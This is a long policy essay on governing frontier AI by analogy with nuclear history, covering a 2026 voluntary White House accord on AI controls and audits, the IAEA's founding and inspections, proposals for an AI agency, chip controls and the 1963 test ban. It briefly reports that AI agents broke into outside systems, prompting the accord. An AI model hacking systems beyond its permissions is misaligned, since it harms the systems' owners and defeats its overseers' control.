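On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told federal agencies that day to call AI "super intelligence". The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

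The text fills a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that companies should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
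2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three.

All of this is voluntary. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, the negotiator argues, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards.

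Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg called it a starting point, and Amodei called it "a start". The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

Critics were harsher. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves and face no consequences for a breach, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, pointed out that key terms such as "alignment" have no definition or measure. The psychologist Gary Marcus summed up the companies' position as "We agree not to be regulated", which goes too far given the sentence about future laws. His stronger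 criticism is that the accord requires less than at least some of its signatories had said they would accept. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for slower development and for compulsory rules on every American frontier company, with outside evaluators permanently embedded in each. Sam Altman had agreed and promised to accept such evaluators, and Musk had written "Dario is right".

A reactor operator's obligations are of a different kind:

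| | Power reactor licence | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who owns or runs a reactor | Nobody |
| Permission before starting | From a federal commission | None |
| Who sets the safety standard | The commission | The companies |
| Who checks | Federal inspectors | Company staff, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| Penalty for a breach | Fines, prosecution or loss of the licence | None |
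| Government powers in an emergency | Take back the fuel or run the plant | None |
| Who pays for an accident | Operators, up to a cap | No provision |

The lack of a common standard weakens even the outside audit. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company that set modest goals for its controls could pass. Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary "Self-Policing" Accord* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Trump who should be held accountable if an AI agent committed a crime, he answered by talking about the technology's new name.

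Self-policing is sometimes effective. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and it has a good reputation. But those operators share the cost of any large accident, so each has a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and they know that the federal regulator can close a plant. AI companies that meet to set standards under the accord will have neither incentive.

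### Company heads and the Manhattan Project

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks on the day of the accord, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) examines private control by comparing the heads of frontier companies with the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Company heads similarly decide, as individuals, whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Gibbons concludes that goodwill is not a sound basis for policy and that oversight must apply to every company.

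The comparison is loose in that a nuclear launch takes minutes and nobody can undo it, while a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. It fits much better when a company publishes the model's weights, which it cannot recall. Company heads also answer to their boards, at least formally, and the accord's fourth layer relies on this. But OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

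Gibbons also compares how governments guard nuclear weapons with how companies handle AI. American officials use "surety" to mean keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. AI companies have taken some precautions, such as showing a new model to trusted users first, but their business depends on distributing models quickly and widely. Gibbons argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they need the same surety as warheads, though this may not be achievable.

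The article also criticizes the idea of AI as a new Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers, and recalls that Einstein came to regret his 1939 letter to Roosevelt. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Allied investigators had found by the end of 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet the Manhattan Project carried on, which shows that a race started out of fear of a rival can continue after the rival has dropped out.

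The label also obscures a difference in ownership. Roosevelt or Truman could have stopped the Manhattan Project with an order because it had one owner, whereas no single person could stop all the companies now racing to build more capable AI.

### Binding companies without owning them

Supporters of an AI treaty can fairly reply that treaties bind states, and states can then bind companies. Civil nuclear power is an example. Congress let American companies own nuclear fuel in 1964, four years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors have visited privately owned power stations in Japan and Germany for decades.

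The chemical industry is a closer match for AI than the nuclear industry is, because it was private from the start. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each member state must pass laws that apply the ban to everyone on its territory, and international inspectors visit commercial plants. The main American chemical trade association helped shape the treaty and lobbied the Senate to approve it. But chemical companies earned almost nothing from poison gas, and they faced trade restrictions if their country stayed out of the treaty. A limit on frontier AI would restrict AI companies' main products, so they have much more reason to resist.

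Governments could also nationalise the companies. In 1946 there was little private nuclear property to buy, but the US government would now have to buy large AI companies, and the Constitution requires it to pay fair compensation. At the valuations discussed in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $3.4 trillion, more than half of what the federal government collects in a year. The president could not seize them without authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman needed it to take over the steel mills during the Korean War. Buying the companies would also not stop their researchers from leaving.

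Licensing is much cheaper than ownership, and the 1954 Act shows that it can give a government most of the same control. Congress would need to define which models require a licence and create a regulator able to judge them. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that draft state and federal rules already include internal controls and outside auditors, so legislators would have something to build on.

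Ownership therefore seems to have made nuclear agreements easier to reach, though a government could probably use law instead. Ownership did not by itself make governments cautious. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress abolished it in 1974, and the superpowers built their huge arsenals under state ownership. The United States has no licensing law for AI, and in September 2026 its president was telling the companies to police themselves. If American diplomats offered China a limit on training, Chinese officials could reasonably ask how Washington would make its own companies obey, and the accord would not help the Americans answer.

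## How the IAEA traded benefits for inspection

The Baruch Plan would have taken the most dangerous nuclear plants out of national control. The IAEA, which opened eleven years later, required much less. A country could get help with civilian nuclear work if it promised not to use the help for weapons and let inspectors check that it kept the promise. Joining the agency did not by itself oblige a country to accept inspectors. Several proposals for an international AI agency borrow this exchange of help for inspection.

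### Eisenhower's fuel bank

By 1953 the American policy of secrecy had failed. The Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and Canada was running a large research reactor. Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the Manhattan Project, had built a reactor together. On 8 December President Dwight Eisenhower warned the UN General Assembly that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn what the nuclear powers knew.

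In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed a "bank of fissionable material". The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles, and a new international agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. He thought the plan's great virtue was that governments could start without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system, which they had failed to do in 1946.

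Eisenhower also hoped that the bank would slowly disarm the superpowers by reducing their stocks of fissile material until neither could launch a knock-out blow. But equal contributions would use up a larger share of the smaller stockpile. He wrote in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The Soviet Union therefore had little reason to agree.

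According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the United States eventually pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The Soviet share would have made about two bombs if it had been highly enriched, which it was not. Between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700. Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, calls the uranium bank a technical fix that could not work until the American and Soviet governments had decided to disarm.

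### Soviet objections and a change of mind

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread stocks of bomb material around the world, since reactors make plutonium. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, doubted this until an aide, Gerard Smith, told him that Molotov was better informed. Smith recalled that when Soviet diplomats asked how the United States would prevent this spread, the best available answer was that "ways could be found". The Soviet government also wanted countries to renounce nuclear weapons first, as it had in 1946.

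In May 1954 the United States announced it would go ahead anyway. It drafted a charter with seven other countries, five of which it chose because they produced uranium. A bank made little sense without Soviet deposits, so the Americans now described the agency as a clearing house that would match countries needing nuclear supplies with countries that had them.

The Soviet Union joined the negotiations in July 1955. Fischer thinks this would have been inconceivable in the last years before Stalin's death in 1953. The superpowers had also begun to compete for friends by offering research reactors, and a Soviet boycott would have left the new agency to the Americans.

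In August 1955, some 1,500 delegates attended a UN conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had already predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The conference's president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, expected scientists to master fusion power within twenty years. France published the method for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, which had been a closely guarded secret. The conference left many governments wanting reactors, which gave them a reason to accept conditions on getting them.

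The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* describes the Americans and Soviets as understanding each other strikingly well at times during the talks. Agreement was easier than in 1946 because neither superpower had to give up a weapon or open its own bomb plants to inspectors. The hardest arguments were with the countries that expected to be inspected.

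### India and the Board of Governors

India joined the drafting group in February 1956, along with the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Brazil. Its delegates wanted to postpone the subject of inspection and settle terms case by case. They opposed safeguards on natural uranium, arguing that countries with their own deposits would escape them. They also objected to safeguards that followed material from one generation to the next. Under these rules, if the agency supplied uranium, it would inspect the plutonium made from it, then whatever a reactor made from that plutonium, so a country that had once accepted help would never be free of inspectors.

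The United States, Britain and Canada defeated most of these proposals, but India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement". At the final conference in New York that autumn, Bhabha attacked a clause that let the agency take custody of any plutonium a country did not immediately need. He said it would put such countries under the control of "23 gentlemen in Vienna". French and Swiss delegates found a compromise. Under the final text, a country keeps what it needs for research and for reactors it has named. The agency can hold the rest but must return it promptly on request, and the returned plutonium stays under safeguards.

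The 23 gentlemen were the Board of Governors, which approves inspection agreements and judges whether countries are keeping them. An early draft had reserved ten of sixteen seats for the main suppliers of technology and uranium. India proposed dividing the world into eight regions. Some weeks later one of its delegates warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age, as Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*. The drafters built the final formula on India's regions:

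| Seats | Who held them | First members |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The most advanced nuclear countries | US, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
| 5 | The most advanced country in each region without one of those five | Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan, Australia |
| 3 | Other uranium producers and a supplier of technical help, in rotation | Czechoslovakia, Portugal, Sweden |
| 10 | Countries elected by all members | Argentina, Egypt, Pakistan and seven others |

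In practice, this gave India a permanent seat on the Board it had feared. The Board decides by majority, so no country can veto its decisions. But it refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the great powers have a veto. The IAEA's founders left that veto in place, though Baruch had fought to remove it.

The formula did not please everyone. Within three years, African countries complained that they had too few seats, and the People's Republic of China, which the organisers had not invited, did not decide to join until 1983. But enough countries accepted the formula for the Statute to take effect on 29 July 1957.

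### What a country accepted in return for help

Under the Statute, which the IAEA publishes in its amended form, the agency has two aims: to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. The exchange works in steps:

1. A country asks for help with a project, such as fuel for a research reactor. The Board considers whether the plan is useful, feasible and safe.
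2. The country signs an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose, and accepts safeguards on the project.
3. The agency examines the reactor's design. The country keeps operating records and sends in reports.
4. Inspectors visit to account for the material. They may go at all times to all places, data and people involved with the safeguarded items.
5. If they find a violation, the Board tells the country to correct it and informs all members and the UN. It can then cut off help and ask for the equipment and material back.

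These powers were strong on paper, but they covered only the project, not the whole country. A government could have one reactor under inspection and build another nearby that no inspector saw. The main penalty was the loss of the agency's help, which would not deter a country that could get the same help elsewhere.

Late in the negotiations, Thailand, apparently prompted by the United States, proposed a clause allowing any state to ask the agency to inspect its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would volunteer. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made them compulsory for most states.

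### The slow start of inspection

The agency did very little inspecting in its first years. It hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's review of *Inspectors for Peace*, a book by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich. Negotiators had struggled to explain how inspections would work in practice, and developing countries suspected the great powers of using inspections to keep nuclear technology to themselves.

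American experts also had doubts. Before the Statute was finished, they looked into "spiking" nuclear material with a strong radiation source to make it easier to track, but found this impractical. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need forty full-time inspectors.

The system's first test came in 1958, when Japan asked for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor and the agency had to devise inspection terms for that one transaction. The first general rules, as Belfield notes, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The agency extended them to larger reactors in 1964, to plants that separate plutonium in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968.

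For most of this time, the IAEA's leaders saw inspection as secondary. In his 1961 farewell speech to the General Assembly, according to a United Nations record, the agency's first head, Sterling Cole, named its two main purposes as scientific cooperation between East and West and help for developing countries. Röhrlich (2022), in *Inspectors for Peace*, describes the agency's role in both promoting and policing nuclear technology as a paradox, because spreading know-how risked helping more countries get the bomb.

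### The Indian bomb

India is the standard example of that risk. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes but did not have to admit inspectors. Indian engineers built a plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, and on 18 May 1974 India used the plutonium in a nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful.

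Two IAEA inspectors were in India that day. One of them, Dimitri Perricos, wondered why people at his hotel were smirking until he saw the newspapers (Reyes 2024, *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*). The agency had the right to inspect some Indian reactors, including those at the American-built power station at Tarapur, but not CIRUS.

Critics had seen the problem early. The official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, called promoting and controlling nuclear energy internationally "contradictory". In 1956 John Hall, a Commission official, asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace. He answered no, because other suppliers would take over and care less about where the material went.

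Fischer defends the policy on similar grounds, arguing that governments could slow the spread of nuclear technology but not stop it, so the choice was whether it spread with or without controls. In Fischer's view, whether a country built a bomb depended far more on how secure it felt than on its access to technology. An anecdote about Bhabha fits this, because it suggests his interest in a bomb came before foreign help. According to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*, a cousin of Prime Minister Nehru asked Bhabha in 1951, before any foreign reactor had arrived, why he was not planning a bomb, and he replied, "The old man won't let me."

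Statistical research is less favourable to the policy. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023), which considers the IAEA as a precedent, cites two studies. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they felt threatened. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern for the IAEA's own assistance with nuclear fuel. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought more help, so the studies do not prove that the help caused the programmes, though they make it hard to believe that it had no effect.

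Canada and the United States helped India without insisting on inspection, so the Indian case is a better argument against that kind of help than against trading help for inspection. Hall's and Fischer's reply is weak because it would justify almost any export, since someone else might always have sold the same thing.

### Proposals for an AI agency

The proposals for an AI agency differ in how much of the IAEA they copy. OpenAI's 2023 statement is mostly about control. Demis Hassabis spoke in 2025 of an IAEA-like monitor alongside an international research centre, but his 2026 proposal is for an American body. Belfield's proposal copies both halves of the IAEA's mission, sharing the technology's benefits and preventing its misuse. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe named his 2024 plan, "Chips for Peace", after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme.

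| Proposal | Powers | Members |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Inspect systems above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits, test safety, restrict deployment | Not specified |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if dangers grow | An American-led body |
| Belfield | Set safety standards, monitor compliance, audit data centres, share benefits | Grows out of the AI safety institutes of ten countries and the EU |
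| O'Keefe, 2024 | Members regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and stop outsiders from undercutting them | The United States and its allies at first |

Belfield's agency would develop gradually, as the IAEA did. National institutes would first test models and agree on methods. Governments would turn these methods into common standards at international summits, which China has attended. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their promises, and later try out remote monitoring and visits to data centres. Training runs above about $10^{26}$ operations would get the closest attention.

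None of the four proposals includes a detailed equivalent of the IAEA's Board of Governors. The IAEA's founders spent much of their time deciding who would govern the agency, because countries that expected to be inspected wanted a say in the inspections. An AI agency that began with American allies would postpone that argument until it asked India or Brazil to join.

### The case against copying the IAEA

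Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, praise the IAEA's record but argue that it depended on features of nuclear weapons that AI lacks. Bomb makers need particular materials, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is software with uses across society, and companies design it to spread as widely as possible. Once developers publish a model, nobody can contain it.

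Afina and Lewis also object that the motives differ. Governments created the IAEA because they feared nuclear war, whose effects were known. In June 2023, the two saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and they worried that talk of one was drawing attention away from harms already happening to minorities and people in poorer countries. They preferred a regulator that approves products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and an international panel that assesses evidence, like the one on climate change.

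Belfield replies that although a finished model may be intangible, it is trained in physical data centres, so inspectors could monitor the training run much as they monitor an enrichment plant. Testing the models would supply the missing evidence, on this view. Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in *Going Nuclear?*, likewise point out that all computing takes space and energy. They add that the IAEA had thirteen years to build skill and trust before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it its main job in 1970, and they see this as a reason to found an AI agency early.

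The two sides are partly discussing different stages. Belfield is right about training, and Afina and Lewis are right about copying, so an agency could plausibly inspect how a frontier model is made but not how it is used after publication. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres unnecessary. Belfield's argument about evidence has become stronger since 2023, now that AI agents have broken into outside systems. The argument for starting early is also sound, though an AI agency might not get thirteen quiet years.

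### What an AI agency could withhold

This kind of exchange works only if countries want the benefit and cannot get it without accepting inspection. The IAEA soon lost control of the second condition because countries could get nuclear material directly from the United States. Many members of the US Congress wanted to decide for themselves who received American material, and by the end of 1959 the United States had made cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Only two power reactors, in Mexico and Yugoslavia, ever went through the IAEA as formal projects, and even those came directly from the manufacturer.

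The IAEA became an inspector because the United States wrote safeguards into its own agreements and later handed the inspections over to the agency. Suppliers had leverage only as long as they all insisted on safeguards. In the late 1950s, for example, France agreed to provide Israel with the Dimona reactor and the technology for separating plutonium, outside the IAEA's control.

For AI, the most obvious benefit to withhold is chips. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The supply is unusually concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the main list of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Demand is also strong, because most countries have little compute of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates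 that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent, and that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips.

Smugglers have evaded chip controls, however. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up. Chips also give a supplier less lasting leverage than fuel does. A reactor stops if nobody refuels it, while a chip runs for years after its supplier has cut off the buyer, although newer models will outperform it.

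Access to models that run on their developers' computers is easier to withdraw. Offering it would also avoid part of the Indian problem, since the customer gets answers but not the weights. Published models are the obstacle, because a government that lost access to American systems could download a Chinese one, such as DeepSeek's R1, which its makers built despite American restrictions on chips. Gomes concludes that restricting access would mostly drive use out of sight, and proposes letting countries keep open models if the chips that run them have built-in safeguards. An IAEA-like body would oversee the arrangement.

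For a country with few chips and no frontier developer, these benefits might be enough to justify accepting inspection, provided that American and Chinese suppliers insisted on the same terms. But the United States and China, which train nearly all frontier models, already have their own chips and models, so an agency would have almost nothing to withhold from them. The superpowers were in the same position in 1957. The IAEA's exchange did not affect their weapons programmes, and Fischer judges that the agency remained essentially irrelevant to the arms race for nearly forty years. An AI agency that offered only chips and access could inspect data centres in Brazil while the most dangerous training went uninspected in California and Beijing. The United States and China would need a different reason to admit inspectors, such as assurance that the other was being inspected too.

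## Fallout, the Cuban crisis and the 1963 test ban

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It followed nine years of public alarm about fallout, the radioactive debris that falls to the ground after a nuclear explosion. The bombing of Hiroshima had not led to a treaty, so the test ban is the main historical evidence that a visible danger can lead to one. Fallout explains much of what the treaty covered, but it explains less well why the three governments signed in 1963, after nearly five years of failed talks.

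### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered for the United Nations. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off a second reaction in which light atoms fuse. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and no more than 8 (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The official account of the error is still secret, but the usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, as almost inert, and it produced extra fusion fuel when fast neutrons hit it.

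The bomb went off just above a reef, dug a crater a mile wide and sucked up pulverised coral, which came down as radioactive ash. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) records that American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel. The people of Rongelap, 110 miles away, waited two days for rescue while the ash fell on them.

The US government had meant to keep the details quiet. But a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, had been fishing 14 miles outside the official danger area, and its 23 crew members reached their home port on 14 March with radiation sickness. Later research estimated their dose at 290 roentgens, when the limit for Atomic Energy Commission staff was 3.9. American specialists refused to tell the Japanese doctors what was in the ash, citing security, and the US embassy asked whether any of the fishermen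 had communist connections. But Japan had no atomic secrecy rules, so its scientists could publish what they found. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of liver disease, which the radiation had probably made worse.

The news frightened people in Japan, who ate fish every day. In May 1954, women in the Suginami district of Tokyo began collecting signatures against hydrogen bombs, and by August 1955 more than 30 million people had signed, about a third of the population. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The Marshall Islanders also petitioned the United Nations. American officials called their requests reasonable but continued testing. Japan received $2 million within a year, while the islanders received nothing for their exposure until the mid-1960s.

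### From fallout to milk to bone

Large explosions also pushed radioactive material into the stratosphere, and it came down across the whole world over months and years. Parents worried most about strontium-90, a product of fission. It has a half-life of about 28 years, so about half of what fell in 1960 was still there in 1988.

Strontium resembles calcium chemically and follows it through the food chain. Rain and snow carry strontium-90 onto pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of it passes into their milk. Children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth, where it keeps irradiating the bone and the nearby marrow, which makes blood cells. About half the strontium-90 in people's diet came from milk, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group in St Louis.

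The group was following a suggestion by the biochemist Herman Kalckar, published in *Nature* in August 1958. The crown of a tooth absorbs strontium as it forms and then retains the strontium, so a tooth lost at seven records what the child absorbed around birth. From December 1958, volunteers under Louise Reiss, a physician, distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and families sent in teeth with background information about the child. Dental researchers at Washington University measured the strontium in pooled batches, with a federal grant of $197,454. Reiss's 1961 paper in *Science*, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, drew on 20,439 teeth from the first two years. The survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth, though the laboratory left about 100,000 of them unused, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000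 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

The laboratory's results are set out by Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. Strontium in teeth rose and fell in proportion to strontium in local milk:

$$C_{\text{tooth}} = K \times C_{\text{milk}}$$

Both are in picocuries per gram of calcium, and a picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute. In a baby's incisor, 32 percent of the crown forms before birth and 68 percent afterwards. A pregnant woman's diet has about 1.6 times as much strontium per gram of calcium as milk does, but her body filters it, so the ratio in the unborn child is only about 18 percent of the ratio in her diet. For a bottle-fed baby the figure is about 80 percent. Together these give

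$$K \approx (0.32 \times 1.6 \times 0.18) + (0.68 \times 0.8) \approx 0.64,$$

close to the 0.63 that Rosenthal reports.

| Year of birth | Strontium-90 in St Louis incisors (picocuries per gram of calcium) |
|---|---|
| Before 1950 | Negligible |
| 1952–54 | 0.45 |
| 1956 | 2.19 |
| 1957 | 2.79 |
| 1958 | 3.46 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 |

The Becker Medical Library's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*, the university's own account, credits early results with helping persuade President Kennedy to negotiate. The dates limit how far this can be true, because children lose their incisors at six or seven. In the summer of 1963 the survey could therefore show the rise only for those born up to about 1957. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* cites a fiftyfold increase between children born in 1950 and in 1963, but nobody could have known that until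 years after the treaty. Milk gave a much faster warning. In June 1963, the month before the final talks, strontium-90 in St Louis milk averaged 38 picocuries per gram of calcium, the highest monthly figure Rosenthal gives.

The tooth survey also measured the children's exposure to fallout but did not follow their health. Several years after the ban, Rosenthal still described the biological effects of such doses as unknown. A federal study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths from cancer in the United States, but nobody can tell which deaths it caused.

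### Scientists against testing

Scientists in several countries campaigned as well. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed days before his death. Its eleven signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and cited the Japanese fishermen as proof of how far fallout could spread. They asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, did so in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, as guests of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The Pugwash meetings became a regular private channel between scientists on the two sides.

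In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling drafted a public appeal for a test ban, with help from Barry Commoner, who later co-founded the St Louis committee. Pauling argued that every test added to the radiation reaching people everywhere and would harm children not yet born. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, was the most prominent of those who disagreed. He thought the risk from fallout was trivial and further tests were essential. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies had raised doubts about strontium-90 in food.

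### The moratorium and its collapse

By 1958 the protests had drawn the attention of top American officials. Eisenhower had complained as early as May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by persuading the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, to agree to a conference of experts on whether anyone could police a ban.

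The experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to 1 kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year. All three powers hurried through a last round of tests, opened negotiations on 31 October, and stopped testing for nearly three years.

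The experts had left open who would staff the posts and who could order an inspection. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how far apart the Western and Soviet answers were. The Western plan needed some 10,000 people to run the posts, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat, and all the technical staff at each post would be foreigners. Inspectors would routinely visit the site of any tremor that nobody could identify as natural. Under the Soviet plan, each country would run its own posts with one or two foreign observers, and inspections would be rare and subject to a veto.

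The dispute worsened in January 1959, when the United States announced that its latest underground tests had shown explosions to be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegates refused to reopen the question. They were right to doubt the American numbers, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

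Even so, by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had nearly agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones. They left the number of inspections to be decided at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, and the summit collapsed. In August the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year, while the American figure was 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

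On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. At the end of October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, despite a UN resolution urging it not to. The United States resumed underground tests that September and atmospheric ones the following April. In 1962, eight years after Bravo and with the protests at full strength, the nuclear powers, now including France, held a record 178 tests (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

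### Cuba and the number of inspections

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. On the 27th a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over the island, and the US Navy dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later estimated the odds of war at between one in three and even.

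Both leaders wanted to reduce tension afterwards, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to install a hotline between Moscow and Washington. Khrushchev had already written to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept two or three inspections a year under a test ban, after a year of refusing any. He said an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but Dean denied this. The United States asked for eight to ten and later seven. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but Khrushchev refused to go above three.

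The number mattered because it affected a cheat's chances. American officials had originally arrived at 20 by aiming to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about a hundred a year. If inspectors choose a fraction $f$ of the tremors at random, their chance of catching at least one of $m$ secret tests is

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

A country that cheated five times would face a 67 percent chance of exposure with 20 inspections, but only 14 percent with three. The real chance of exposure was higher, because by 1962 new research had shown that there were fewer ambiguous tremors than previously thought, and intelligence could direct inspectors to likely sites. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought the risk of some cheating was smaller than the risk of having no treaty.

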